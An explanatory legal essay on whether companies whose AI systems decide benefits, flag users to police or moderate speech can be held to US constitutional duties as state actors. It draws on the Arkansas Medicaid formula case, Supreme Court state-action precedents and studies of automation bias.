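# Holding AI companies to public-law duties when they decide eligibility, suspicion or speech

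## When a company's AI decides what a government would decide

Governments decide who receives public benefits, whom the police should suspect and what people may say in public. Companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make some of these decisions, or shape them so heavily that the official who signs off on them adds little. A government making these decisions owes public-law duties to the people affected, chiefly fair procedure, stated reasons, equal treatment and openness. In the United States, whether a company owes the same duties depends largely on its relationship to the government.

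An early case comes from Arkansas. Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and does not have full use of her hands. In 2008 she joined a state programme under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, that pays for a carer at home. A nurse assessed her and allotted 56 hours of help a week, the most the programme allowed. In 2016 an assessor came for the yearly review, asked much the same questions as before and typed the answers into a laptop. The computer returned 32 hours, though Dobbs's condition had not improved. According to *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019), by Crawford and Schultz of New York University, the system gave no explanation, the assessor could not help, and neither could the state when Dobbs complained.

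The algorithm was simple by today's standards, running to about 20 printed pages. It scored some 60 items from the assessment and used a kind of flowchart to sort each person into a category that set their hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours a month. InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers, had designed the tool, a software company had implemented it, and the state chose how many hours went with each category. Arkansas officials defended the change by saying that the nurses' judgment had left room for favouritism. After Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, it emerged that the software company had used a version that left out diabetes and had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which Dobbs has. The coding error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. In 2018 a state judge barred the formula, which the state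 had used for about 8,000 people, until the state announced rules for it (Associated Press, 2018).

### Eligibility, suspicion and speech

Dobbs lost her hours through an eligibility decision, which determines whether a person gets a benefit and how much. For example, Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, is now running a pilot in six states that uses AI to help review whether to approve certain care in advance. Doctors who skip the approval step face a medical review and may go unpaid, according to Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), press reports compiled by an advocacy group critical of the administration.

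A decision about suspicion singles a person out for investigation, arrest or penalty. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses automated systems to search users' conversations for signs of planned violence, and trained staff read what the systems flag. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company tells the police when staff see an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a means or a time. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026.

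OpenAI did not disclose which agencies received the referrals or how many led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In one public case, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo has this story third-hand, from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC. Not reporting a user also carries legal risk. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to alert the authorities to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from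 British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

Decisions about speech determine what people may publish and who keeps an account. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, plans to rely more on AI and less on outside human moderators to enforce its content rules. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board accepts that only AI can keep up with billions of posts a day, but doubts that it can recognise humour or legitimate political criticism, especially in languages with little training data.

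### Whom the company is acting for

In Arkansas, the software company worked for the government under contract, as do the companies behind many of the AI systems in federal agencies. Those agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before, according to a Brookings review that the Revolving Door Project cites. Companies also do contract work for immigration enforcement. Under a contract worth about $30 million, the data company Palantir built a platform that the Department of Homeland Security can use to approve raids, book arrests and assign people to deportation flights.

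OpenAI's police referrals differ in that the company reads users' conversations under its own policies, without an agency hiring it to do so. It decides what looks dangerous and passes the result to a government that may act on it. Such reports can be very numerous. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for suspected child sexual exploitation, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Over the same six months, it received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. Federal law requires a company to report child abuse material once it knows of it, but most of the information here reached the authorities because OpenAI had searched for it.

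A company may also govern its own users with no government involved. When OpenAI bans someone for breaking its rules, there is usually no outside party, and OpenAI itself reviews any appeal. Meta has gone further by setting up the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual cases bind the company, though its general recommendations do not. In one case, the Board overturned Meta's removal of a video that Taiwanese authorities had posted to warn people about scams. The Board has this power because Meta agreed to it, and Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board.

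The legal answer depends on the company's relation to the government. Someone harmed by a contractor has the best chance of showing that the contractor's conduct counts as the government's, though a contract alone is not enough. When a company acts alone and passes on what it finds, the answer depends largely on whether officials prompted or directed the search. When a company merely enforces its own terms on its own users, the Constitution mostly does not apply, and the user has to rely on the contract or a statute. A single conversation can also move from one relation to another, because the same flag in OpenAI's systems may lead to a closed account, which is a private matter, or to a police file.

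### The Constitution, due process and Section 1983

The US Constitution mostly sets rules for government. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment puts the same limit on the federal government. Neither amendment applies to an ordinary business. A shop that bans a customer without giving a reason may have broken a contract or a consumer law, but it has not violated the customer's constitutional rights.

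Crawford and Schultz describe the assumption behind this division as the idea that governments have the greatest power over people's rights and so should meet the strictest standard, while regulation and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) can deal with everyone else. The assumption looks weaker when a company holds a power that used to belong to a government. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) reviews the sizeable literature on technology companies that exert "quasi-state powers". In American constitutional law, however, size and influence are not enough to subject a company to the limits the Constitution places on government, because something has to tie the company's conduct to the state.

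Procedural due process is the right to adequate notice and a fair chance to be heard when government takes away life, liberty or property. "Property" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. A federal court in Idaho applied it to the care budgets of people on Medicaid, and one in Texas applied it to the jobs of public school teachers, so government can deprive someone of property by acting on a number from a computer. Arkansas owed Dobbs the same fair procedure whether a nurse or a laptop worked out her hours. Using the laptop made that duty harder to meet, because an agency that does not know why her hours fell cannot explain the cut to her.

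A person whose rights a state or local authority has violated usually sues under Section 1983, a federal statute that allows suits against those who violate federal rights while acting "under color of" state law, meaning with the state's authority. Private parties can meet that condition too. Courts treat it as more or less equivalent to state action, their term for conduct attributed to government, and they call a person or company whose conduct qualifies a state actor. Roughly, a company qualifies if it did a job that traditionally belongs to government alone, if the state pushed it into the act, or if the two acted jointly. Section 1983 covers only state authority. A company that reviews care for Medicare works for a federal programme, so a patient who wants to sue it over a constitutional violation needs another legal basis.

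Two questions follow, and they are easy to confuse:

- Does the Constitution bind the company as it binds the state?
- Was the government allowed to hand over the power at all?

If the Constitution binds the company, the arrangement can stand, but the company takes on duties. It must not take away people's benefits without notice and a hearing, and they can sue it if it does. Private delegation is a government's transfer of a power or task to a private party. A court that finds the transfer unlawful can undo the arrangement, even if the company treated people fairly. When the power is federal, the main issue is whether an agency supervises the company and keeps it subordinate.

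The delegation question also applies only if a government gave away some of its power. The Medicare pilot fits that description well enough, but OpenAI closing an account under its own terms does not, because no government gave OpenAI that power.

### The accountability gap

Crawford and Schultz describe an accountability gap, in which neither the agency nor the company answers for a decision. They looked at lawsuits over systems used for disability benefits, teacher evaluations, criminal risk scores and unemployment benefits. When people challenged these systems, many state governments took a position that the two scholars sum up as "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand." The vendors (companies that supply, configure or run such systems for a government body) could reply that they had only sold software and were not the government.

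In Arkansas, they write, the state relied almost entirely on contractors and knew very little about how they had written the code, where its errors were or what data they had used to test it. A Houston school district rated its teachers with a private company's secret formula, and no district employee could explain how it produced the scores. The people who sued over benefits in Arkansas and Idaho named only the agencies, so the courts' orders applied only to them. Vendors also moved their systems from state to state, sometimes applying a tool built on one state's records to another state's population. This evidence comes from a handful of lawsuits, so it shows that the gap exists but gives little idea of how common it is.

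As a remedy, Crawford and Schultz propose that courts treat some vendors as state actors. The proposal covers vendors whose systems supply the core logic of the official decision, such as software written to judge who qualifies for care. It does not extend to suppliers of word processors, web browsers or even general-purpose AI.

A simpler view is that suing the agency is enough. The state remains responsible for its own programmes whoever writes the software. A court can order it to stop using a faulty system, and the state, as the customer, can then insist on repairs or change vendors. Crawford and Schultz raise this objection themselves, and the lawsuits lend it some support. The claimants in Arkansas and Idaho won without suing a vendor, and the Houston district settled and stopped using the software.

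Crawford and Schultz begin their reply with *West v. Atkins*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a private doctor who treated prisoners under contract. The Court held that he was a state actor, out of concern that states could otherwise escape their constitutional obligations by contracting them out. Crawford and Schultz see the same danger in software. A vendor that claimants can sue has a reason to prevent the harm. They add that the usual remedy against an agency is an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop, and that a court cannot direct such an order at a vendor outside its jurisdiction, even if the vendor is best placed to correct the error.

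What happened to Dobbs next gives some support to both sides. She got her hours back after a federal judge ruled against the state. Arkansas then changed its notices to comply with the ruling, brought the algorithm back and cut her hours again. The state restored them a second time while she was appealing, around the time the cerebral palsy error came to light. The first victory over the agency therefore improved the notices but left the faulty code running. But litigation against the agency also exposed the fault, even though no vendor was a defendant.

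Crawford and Schultz also accept that there would be less justification for calling vendors state actors if regulators or injured people could pursue the vendors under other laws. When they wrote, almost no jurisdiction had regulated AI rigorously.

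## Working out who made the decision

When Arkansas cut Tammy Dobbs's care, the tool's designer, the software company and the state had all shaped the number on the assessor's laptop. Each organisation made a different choice and could make a different mistake, so asking whether "the algorithm" or "the state" cut her hours is not very useful. Anyone who wants to hold the right party to account first has to work out which organisation made which choice.

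### Tracing one decision

The best starting point is one person's decision on one date, because vendors update software and agencies change settings. The case file should hold the score, the software version, the notice and the name of the official who approved the result. Investigators can then work backwards from these records to answer the other questions.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
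| Who wrote the rule or trained the model? | The contract and its statement of work, which lists each side's tasks; the design specification |
| Who chose the data? | Data-sharing agreements; the vendor's technical documentation |
| Who set the cut-off score? | Configuration records and change requests; project minutes; test reports comparing different cut-offs |
| Who worded the notice? | The statement of work; drafts of the letter and the emails approving them |
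| Who could override the result? | The staff manual; the permissions on each user's account |
| How often did anyone override it? | Override logs, with the reason and the time spent on each case |

The statement of work matters most when a vendor claims that it only supplied software. Crawford and Schultz report that under Michigan's contract for software to detect unemployment fraud, SAS Institute's tasks included defining the requirements and configuring, testing and maintaining the system. But a contract records only what each side promised to do, so test reports and change requests are better evidence of who did the work.

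Several parties often contribute to a decision. SAS produced the secret formula that rated Houston's teachers, but the state supplied the students' test scores, and the federal government had made that type of model a condition of a $4.35 billion grant programme.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a similar history for a child-protection tool in Colorado. A research group, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, trained the tool on about 500,000 past referrals of children to the authorities. The designers chose to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The score therefore forecasts what the authorities will do, which is only a rough guide to whether someone is abusing the child. Local agencies agreed which kinds of information could go in, and the county's social workers then decided which families to investigate, with no fixed cut-off. The record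 is still incomplete, because the designers and the county agreed not to disclose which pieces of information the final model uses.

Sometimes the documents do not exist. Crawford and Schultz cite research by Brauneis and Goodman, who found that governments held few records about how their algorithms were developed, either because nobody had made any or because contractors had kept them. If neither side can show that anyone at the agency discussed the cut-off, the agency probably accepted the one the vendor supplied.

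### What moving a cut-off does

In an invented example, a state agency runs 10,000 food-assistance claims, 300 of them fraudulent, through a vendor's fraud model, which scores each claim from 0 to 100. The agency stops payment on every claim at or above a cut-off score until an investigator has looked at it.

| Cut-off | Payments stopped | Of these, fraudulent | Of these, honest | Fraudulent claims missed |
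|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 180 |
| 70 | 500 | 210 | 290 | 90 |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 stops payments to 300 more households, 90 of them fraudulent and 210 honest. A household with a score of 74 now loses its food money, although neither the model nor anyone's score has changed.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many honest households the agency is willing to leave without payment to catch one more fraud, and statistics cannot settle that. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI advice to judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of threshold for criminal risk scores "a normative rather than an empirical matter", and the point holds for benefits too.

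Now suppose the contract asked the vendor to flag "high-risk claims" without specifying a cut-off. The vendor delivered the software with the cut-off set at 70, and an agency official signed the acceptance test. The vendor chose the number, but the agency shares the responsibility because it could have changed it. If the test report gave only an overall accuracy figure, however, agency officials never saw the 210 extra honest households.

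The answer would be different if the agency had seen the table above and picked 70, because the choice would then be its own. If the agency had instead told the vendor that it had enough staff to investigate 500 claims, and left the vendor to set the cut-off to match, the agency would have decided how many households lost their payments and the vendor's model would have selected them.

### Why a signature does not settle it

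An agency can usually name an official who approved the result. The official's signature shows who had the authority to decide, but they may not have weighed the facts at all.

Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* gives an example from federal purchasing, where the rules require a contract award to represent the deciding official's "independent judgment". A short-staffed official receives a fifty-page AI report comparing the bids, finds no apparent errors and adopts it. If a losing bidder sues, the official can recite the ratings but cannot explain why one bid's technical strengths were worth its higher price. Officials have always relied on staff reports, as Tillipman accepts, but they can question their staff. With an AI report, the vendor's licence may deny them the logs and documentation that would explain a rating. The EU's highest court went further in the SCHUFA case, holding that a credit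 score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that reviewers of AI in public services also see only the cases the system sends them. In the invented example, investigators look at the 500 stopped claims and never at the other 9,500. This does little harm when the unseen people are getting paid. It does much more harm when a system automatically rejects low-scoring applicants and passes only the rest to a human, because no reviewer sees the people it wrongly rejects.

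### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. In older experiments with aviation and monitoring tasks, people missed problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias with AI, though the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

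*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment closest to benefits work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food assistance. They also showed 94 of the caseworkers suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy they set between 53% and 100%. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right, and the best chatbots raised that by 27 percentage points. But on the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion cut that by 18 points. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, although only four questions counted as easy.

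The same caseworkers also ignored good advice. On hard questions, those with a chatbot that was always right still scored only 65%. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), so their main problem was that they could not tell good suggestions from bad. These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide eligibility, and they were taking a test rather than working with clients.

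Hiring studies support the same conclusion. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview, over a total of 1,526 screening rounds. They picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI, or when the simulated AI had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

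In a European Commission experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring or lending decisions. The participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, and were no less likely to follow biased advice than fair advice. Interviews and workshops suggested that this was partly because many professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

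In other studies, people mostly keep their own judgment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft, then offered them advice and a chance to change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong would be higher. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against the public's 52%, so they had less reason to take advice.

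Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override risk scores and that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. There is little evidence on whether the overrides make those decisions better or worse.

The most encouraging result comes from the Colorado tool, which Grimon and Mills tested in a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children. They randomly varied whether teams of social workers could see the tool's scores. Teams with access did not mechanically follow the scores, and they investigated about the same share of families as before. Yet hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among the children whose scores they could see. The evidence is not conclusive, because the combined measure of harm only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The workers also had some advantages over the people in the other experiments. They knew what went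 into the score and what it predicted, they could see the new allegation, which the model did not use, and they had to decide unanimously.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, and four that did not. The four that found no bias all used experts doing tasks from their own work, whereas five of the other nine relied on paid online workers with no stake in the answer. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every official who signs a decision is just deferring to the machine, and the claimant needs evidence about the particular officials involved.

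Override logs are the natural place to look for evidence of whether the official or the system made the decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests looking for officials who never override the system, or who approve cases faster than anyone could check them. But a high override rate doesn't prove that the review was good, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, so someone also has to read a sample of the cases and find out whether reviewers had the time and authority to disagree.

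The rate means little without knowing how often the tool is wrong. In the invented example, 290 of the 500 stopped claims are honest, so a proper review should release about 58% of them. If the log shows that investigators released only 25, or 5%, they were mostly approving the tool's decisions without properly reviewing them. A real agency would not know in advance how many stopped claims were honest, but it could estimate the number by having other staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the tool's scores.

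### Purpose-built systems and general-purpose models

A decision is easiest to trace to the people who made it when it comes from a purpose-built system, meaning software designed for one kind of official decision. The designers know that the output will affect something specific, such as a disabled person's hours of care, and their specification has to address who should get more.

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, can draft letters or summarise medical files for an agency, usually through several layers of software. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a contractor connects it to the agency's records and writes its standing instructions. Those instructions may contain the real eligibility test, in a sentence such as "flag any applicant whose reported income looks inconsistent". Tracing a decision therefore requires the exact text of the instructions,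 who wrote them and which version of the model was running when the decision was made.

The developer of the underlying model may know nothing about how it is used. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, note that Anthropic's Claude runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that are common across the federal government. They argue that policy increasingly depends on how agencies configure such tools, and that agencies settle this mainly through purchasing, without the public comment that a new regulation would require.

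But developers sometimes know how their models will be used. In May 2026 Code for America (2026), a non-profit that works on public services, announced that it and Anthropic were designing and testing Claude-based tools for government caseworkers, starting with food assistance. Developers can sometimes control a use, too. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

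*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes drawing a causal graph that links developers, companies that train a model further for a special purpose, deployers and users, so that a court can divide responsibility among them. This would help separate the company that built the general model from the one that turned it into a benefits tool. But the graph depends on records of who did what, and those records are often missing.

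### A hammer or a doctor

In Crawford and Schultz's analogy, the Constitution does not bind the supplier of an AI system if the system is a tool like a hammer. If the system takes on part of an official's decision, the supplier looks more like the prison doctor in *West v. Atkins*, who used professional judgment, than like a firm selling the prison a scalpel or an X-ray machine.

For purpose-built systems, a doctor is a better comparison than a hammer, though an imperfect one. The Arkansas tool had a detailed built-in rule about whose needs counted as greater, and it replaced the judgment of nurses. But a doctor examines the patient and can reconsider, while the tool's designers made their judgment once, in advance, for thousands of people they would never meet. The state also made part of that judgment by setting the hours. The miscoding of cerebral palsy was more like a badly calibrated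 X-ray machine than anyone's professional judgment, which is a reason to trace the particular error before choosing an analogy for the whole system.

Who made the decision also depends on how officials use the system. In Colorado, a team considers the score alongside other evidence. If the county had ordered an investigation of every child above a certain score, the same software would have played a much larger part in the decision.

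With a general-purpose model, the comparison to a hammer fits a developer that sold access to anyone and knew nothing of the benefits office. It does not fit the product as a whole, because a hammer cannot recommend denying someone's claim and give reasons. The contractor who wrote the model's instructions and connected it to the case files is usually closest to the doctor's position, unless the agency dictated the test. A developer comes closer to that position if it helps design the tool for caseworkers, particularly if it also helps decide what the tool should recommend.

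## Testing whether the company is a state actor

Once a claimant knows which organisation made which choice, a US court can consider whether a company's choice counts as the government's. The general standard comes from *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.*, a 1982 Supreme Court case, and has two parts. First, the harm must come from a right or rule that the state created, or from someone for whom the state is responsible. Second, the court must be able to fairly call the defendant a state actor, and this part usually decides cases against companies.

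Judges start from the specific act the claimant complains about. If a vendor wrote a formula, set a cut-off score and worded a notice, a court could attribute one of those acts to the state without attributing the others.

Courts mostly use three tests to decide whether a company is a state actor: public function, compulsion and joint participation. Meeting one is enough. Crawford and Schultz concede that the Supreme Court has applied the tests inconsistently, and the Court has described the question as one of "normative judgment". A lawyer's best argument is therefore usually that a vendor resembles one past defendant more than another.

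### Doing a job that belongs to government

Under the public function test, a private party is a state actor if it exercises a power that government has traditionally and exclusively held. Many private organisations do useful public work, but most fail the test because that work has not been exclusively the government's.

In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a doctor treating prisoners for the state was a state actor. Quincy West tore his Achilles tendon in a North Carolina prison, and the state sent him to Samuel Atkins, a private orthopaedic specialist whom it paid about $52,000 a year to hold two clinics a week at the prison hospital. West alleged that Atkins admitted surgery was needed but refused to schedule it, and discharged him while his ankle was still swollen. State rules barred West from going to another doctor.

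The lower courts had ruled for Atkins because he was a contractor exercising his own professional judgment. The Supreme Court disagreed. It looked at his function within the prison system and gave little weight to the terms of his employment. The Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment, obliged the state to give prisoners adequate medical care. The state had passed that duty to Atkins, who had accepted it by contract.

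In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an electricity company was not a state actor. The company supplied part of Pennsylvania under a state certificate and cut off non-paying customers without a hearing. State regulators had approved a tariff that reserved its right to do so. An encyclopedia entry on the case explains that the Court did not treat this as state approval of the no-hearing policy, and that it found no link between the policy and the company's near-monopoly. The Court also held that supplying electricity was not a public function. Its examples of public functions, in an extract from the opinion published by Oxford University Press, are an election, a company town and a municipal park.

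In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school for children with special needs had dismissed some of its staff. The state funded and regulated the school but had no part in the dismissals, and the Court held that serving the public did not make the school's acts the government's.

The Court narrowed the test further in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had designated a private non-profit to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system, and the non-profit suspended two producers whose film had criticised it. According to Willamette Law Online's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the justices held by five votes to four that the non-profit was not a state actor and that it kept its editorial discretion. The majority compared the city's designation to a government licence, contract or monopoly. According to Justia's *Manhattan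 Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), none of these makes a company a state actor unless it also performs a traditional, exclusive public function. *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), a commentary on the ruling, observes that almost nothing could pass the test, since the precedents were mostly limited to elections and company towns.

In the dissent, Justice Sotomayor considered the channels a public forum, a place where the government must not favour one viewpoint over another. In her view, New York could not escape that duty by "contracting out administration of that forum to a private agent", a passage Hudson quotes in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck*.

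Even the majority accepted, in a footnote citing *West*, that a private party may be a state actor when the government has outsourced one of its constitutional obligations to that party. This footnote matters more for AI vendors than the list of exclusive functions, because governments owe people fair procedure when they take away benefits.

### Being pushed into it by the state

Under the compulsion test, a private decision counts as the state's if officials forced it, or encouraged it so strongly that the law should treat the choice as theirs. Approving or merely allowing a decision is not enough.

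In *Adickes v. S. H. Kress & Co.* (1970), a restaurant in Mississippi had refused to serve a white teacher who came in with Black students. The Supreme Court held that the refusal would count as state action, and that she could succeed against the company, if she proved that it had refused her because of a custom of segregation that the state enforced.

In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), by contrast, nursing homes had moved Medicaid patients to lower levels of care. The state required doctors to fill in a form about each patient's needs, but the Court held that the doctors made the decision, using professional standards the state had not set. The Court later said in *West* that such private decisions might count as state action if they followed "some rule of decision for which the State is responsible."

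In Tammy Dobbs's case, a formula written by private designers determined much of the decision. A vendor would therefore have a weak defence under *Blum* if it claimed that a professional exercised judgment about each person. *Blum* may still help a vendor that chose the formula without being forced to by the state.

Compulsion is an awkward test for vendors. When an agency dictates the formula, the result is easier to attribute to the state, but there is less reason to blame the vendor. A vendor that designed the formula alone is more to blame for its faults, but it more closely resembles the independent doctors in *Blum*. Crawford and Schultz accept that whether a vendor is a state actor depends on who controlled the design and who supplied the training and testing data.

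The most important ruling for companies that help decide benefits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Mfrs. Mut. Ins. Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), which concerned Pennsylvania's system for paying injured workers' medical bills. An insurer that considered a treatment unreasonable or unnecessary could stop paying for it during a review. The insurer filed a one-page form, which a state bureau checked only for completeness before sending the dispute to a randomly selected private organisation of health professionals. Ten workers and two organisations representing employees sued, arguing that insurers had withheld payment without first giving the workers notice and a chance to respond.

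The Court held that the insurers were not state actors because Pennsylvania had allowed them to withhold payment but had not required it. Insurers could refuse payment before the state created its compensation system, and a 1993 reform restored a small part of that freedom. The Court reasoned that if giving someone a legal option counted as encouragement, the state would become responsible for what private parties did with almost any remedy it created.

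The workers also lost on the other two tests. State law placed the duty to pay on employers, so the insurers were not carrying out an obligation of the state. Heavy regulation and what the Court called "paper shuffling" by the bureau did not amount to joint action.

### Acting together with officials

Joint participation covers private parties that carry out the disputed act with officials, or whose organisation is closely bound up with public bodies.

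The creditor in *Lugar* used a Virginia procedure under which officials seized a debtor's property without first hearing from the debtor. The Court held that the creditor had acted jointly with those officials. *Sullivan* later limited this reasoning to cases in which the state has created a system for seizing property at the request of one side in a private dispute. A vendor whose software only sends an agency a list of suspicious claims has a weaker connection to what the agency does next, but the facts would be closer to *Lugar* if the agency automatically stopped payment on everyone listed.

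*Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001) concerned a private association that ran school sports. Most of its members were public schools, and public school officials did nearly all of its important work. The Court called this "pervasive entwinement" and held that the association was a state actor.

Most software companies are unlike that association. They have their own managers and shareholders, and most have customers outside government. A claimant would have to show that the company and the state were entwined in the particular project, for example because the company's staff directed state employees or the two sides tested and repaired the system together. A federal court in Michigan accepted this kind of argument at an early stage of a lawsuit over software for detecting unemployment fraud.

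### Corporations that the government creates

A separate rule applies to corporations that are effectively part of the government. *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) arose after Amtrak, the passenger railway, refused to display an artist's political advertisement at New York's Pennsylvania Station. The Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by special law to pursue governmental aims and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Court reached this result even though Congress had written in the statute that Amtrak was not a government agency.

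This rule does not apply to OpenAI or Palantir, because private founders established them and the government does not appoint their directors. It would matter if Congress set up its own AI corporation and kept control of the board. The government would not satisfy the rule by buying a few shares in an existing company.

### The proposal to treat vendors as state actors

Crawford and Schultz read *West* as a case about access when they argue that vendors who supply the core logic of a decision should be state actors. West could see only the doctors the prison provided. Dobbs likewise could not have her application decided by a different formula, even though many firms write software.

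Some courts have also extended similar reasoning to companies that run prisons or transport prisoners, and to residential treatment centres for children in state care. In *DeBauche v. Trani*, a federal appeals court said that a private party can be a state actor when a state has tried to evade "a clear constitutional duty" by delegating it.

They describe three situations in which the case for liability is especially strong, though a claimant would not need all of them. The first is when the state is too weak to provide a remedy, as in Houston, where the school district could not correct the teacher ratings itself. The second is when other laws do not reach the vendor. In the Michigan lawsuit, for instance, the judge dismissed every state tort claim against the software firms. The third is when the key evidence is a trade secret. SAS at first refused to show its source code to the Houston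 teachers' experts, then let one expert examine the system at its office, on a company laptop, with only pen and paper for notes.

These are reasons for wanting vendors to be liable, but none is part of the three legal tests. Crawford and Schultz admit that courts have never explicitly relied on gaps in regulation to find state action, though they see hints of this reasoning in several important cases. A judge who agreed with them about every gap would still have to find that the vendor met one of the tests.

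Their trade-secrecy argument is also weaker than it seems. Courts can order companies to produce documents without making them defendants, and can limit who sees confidential material. The secrecy even helped the Houston teachers, because the court concluded that they had no meaningful way to check their scores. But it also left them with less evidence for their claim of unequal treatment, and having the vendor as a party would help in a case like that.

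The proposal also works better for some systems than for others. In this table, the reasons and the difficulty with criminal risk scores come from Crawford and Schultz.

| System | Reason to treat the vendor as a state actor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-care formula | It assesses who should receive public benefits, and contractors built it with the agency | The Constitution does not require a state to fund home care |
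| Teacher ratings | The formula rates public employees, using test scores that the state supplied | Private employers rate their staff too |
| Criminal risk scores | Judging whether a defendant is dangerous is a state function | The judge can disregard the score, and it is less clear how far vendors and officials work together |

Their doubts about criminal risk scores concern the compulsion and joint participation tests. They still count risk scoring as a public function, so a vendor could qualify as a state actor on that ground alone.

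Crawford and Schultz cite *Jackson*, which involved an electricity company, as a comparison for their exclusion of general-purpose software and AI. The comparison fits an AI developer that sells the same model to hospitals, banks and welfare offices, but not a contractor that turns the model into a benefits tool.

### Which reading of *West* is right

The disagreement over benefits software is largely about why the prison doctor counted as a state actor. If the reason was that West could not see another doctor, the vendor that wrote Dobbs's formula could well count as one too. The comparison is weaker if the reason was that the Constitution required the state to provide medical care, since Arkansas could have chosen not to pay for carers at all.

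The opinion in *West* mentions both that the prisoner could see no other doctor and that the state had a duty to provide medical care. *Sullivan* stresses the duty, distinguishing *West* because Pennsylvania had no duty of its own to provide injured workers with treatment or compensation. *Jackson* also counts against relying only on the lack of an alternative, because the electricity company was not a state actor even though a household in York could hardly choose another supplier.

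But Arkansas had a constitutional duty to use fair procedure before cutting Dobbs's hours, whereas in *Sullivan* the employers, not the state, owed the money. If Arkansas had hired a company to write the notices, explain the scores and hear complaints, it would have outsourced that duty, and the *Halleck* footnote would favour treating the company as a state actor. The argument is harder to make against a company that only calculated the hours, because the duty to explain the calculation stayed with the state.

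For this reason, a claimant should define the vendor's task narrowly. If she calls it "administering benefits", the company can reply that private insurers do that too. "Deciding whether the state may stop this person's Medicaid care, and telling her why" is much closer to the outsourced obligation that the Court recognised.

### Deciding and recommending

*Sullivan* helps claimants more than its result suggests, because the Court distinguished the insurers from the private health professionals who reviewed the disputed treatments. It wrote that a review organisation's decision, like a judicial official's, "may properly be considered state action". Nobody had sued a review organisation, so the remark does not bind later courts. Still, a company hired to rule on people's claims is more like the reviewers than like an insurer trying to avoid a bill.

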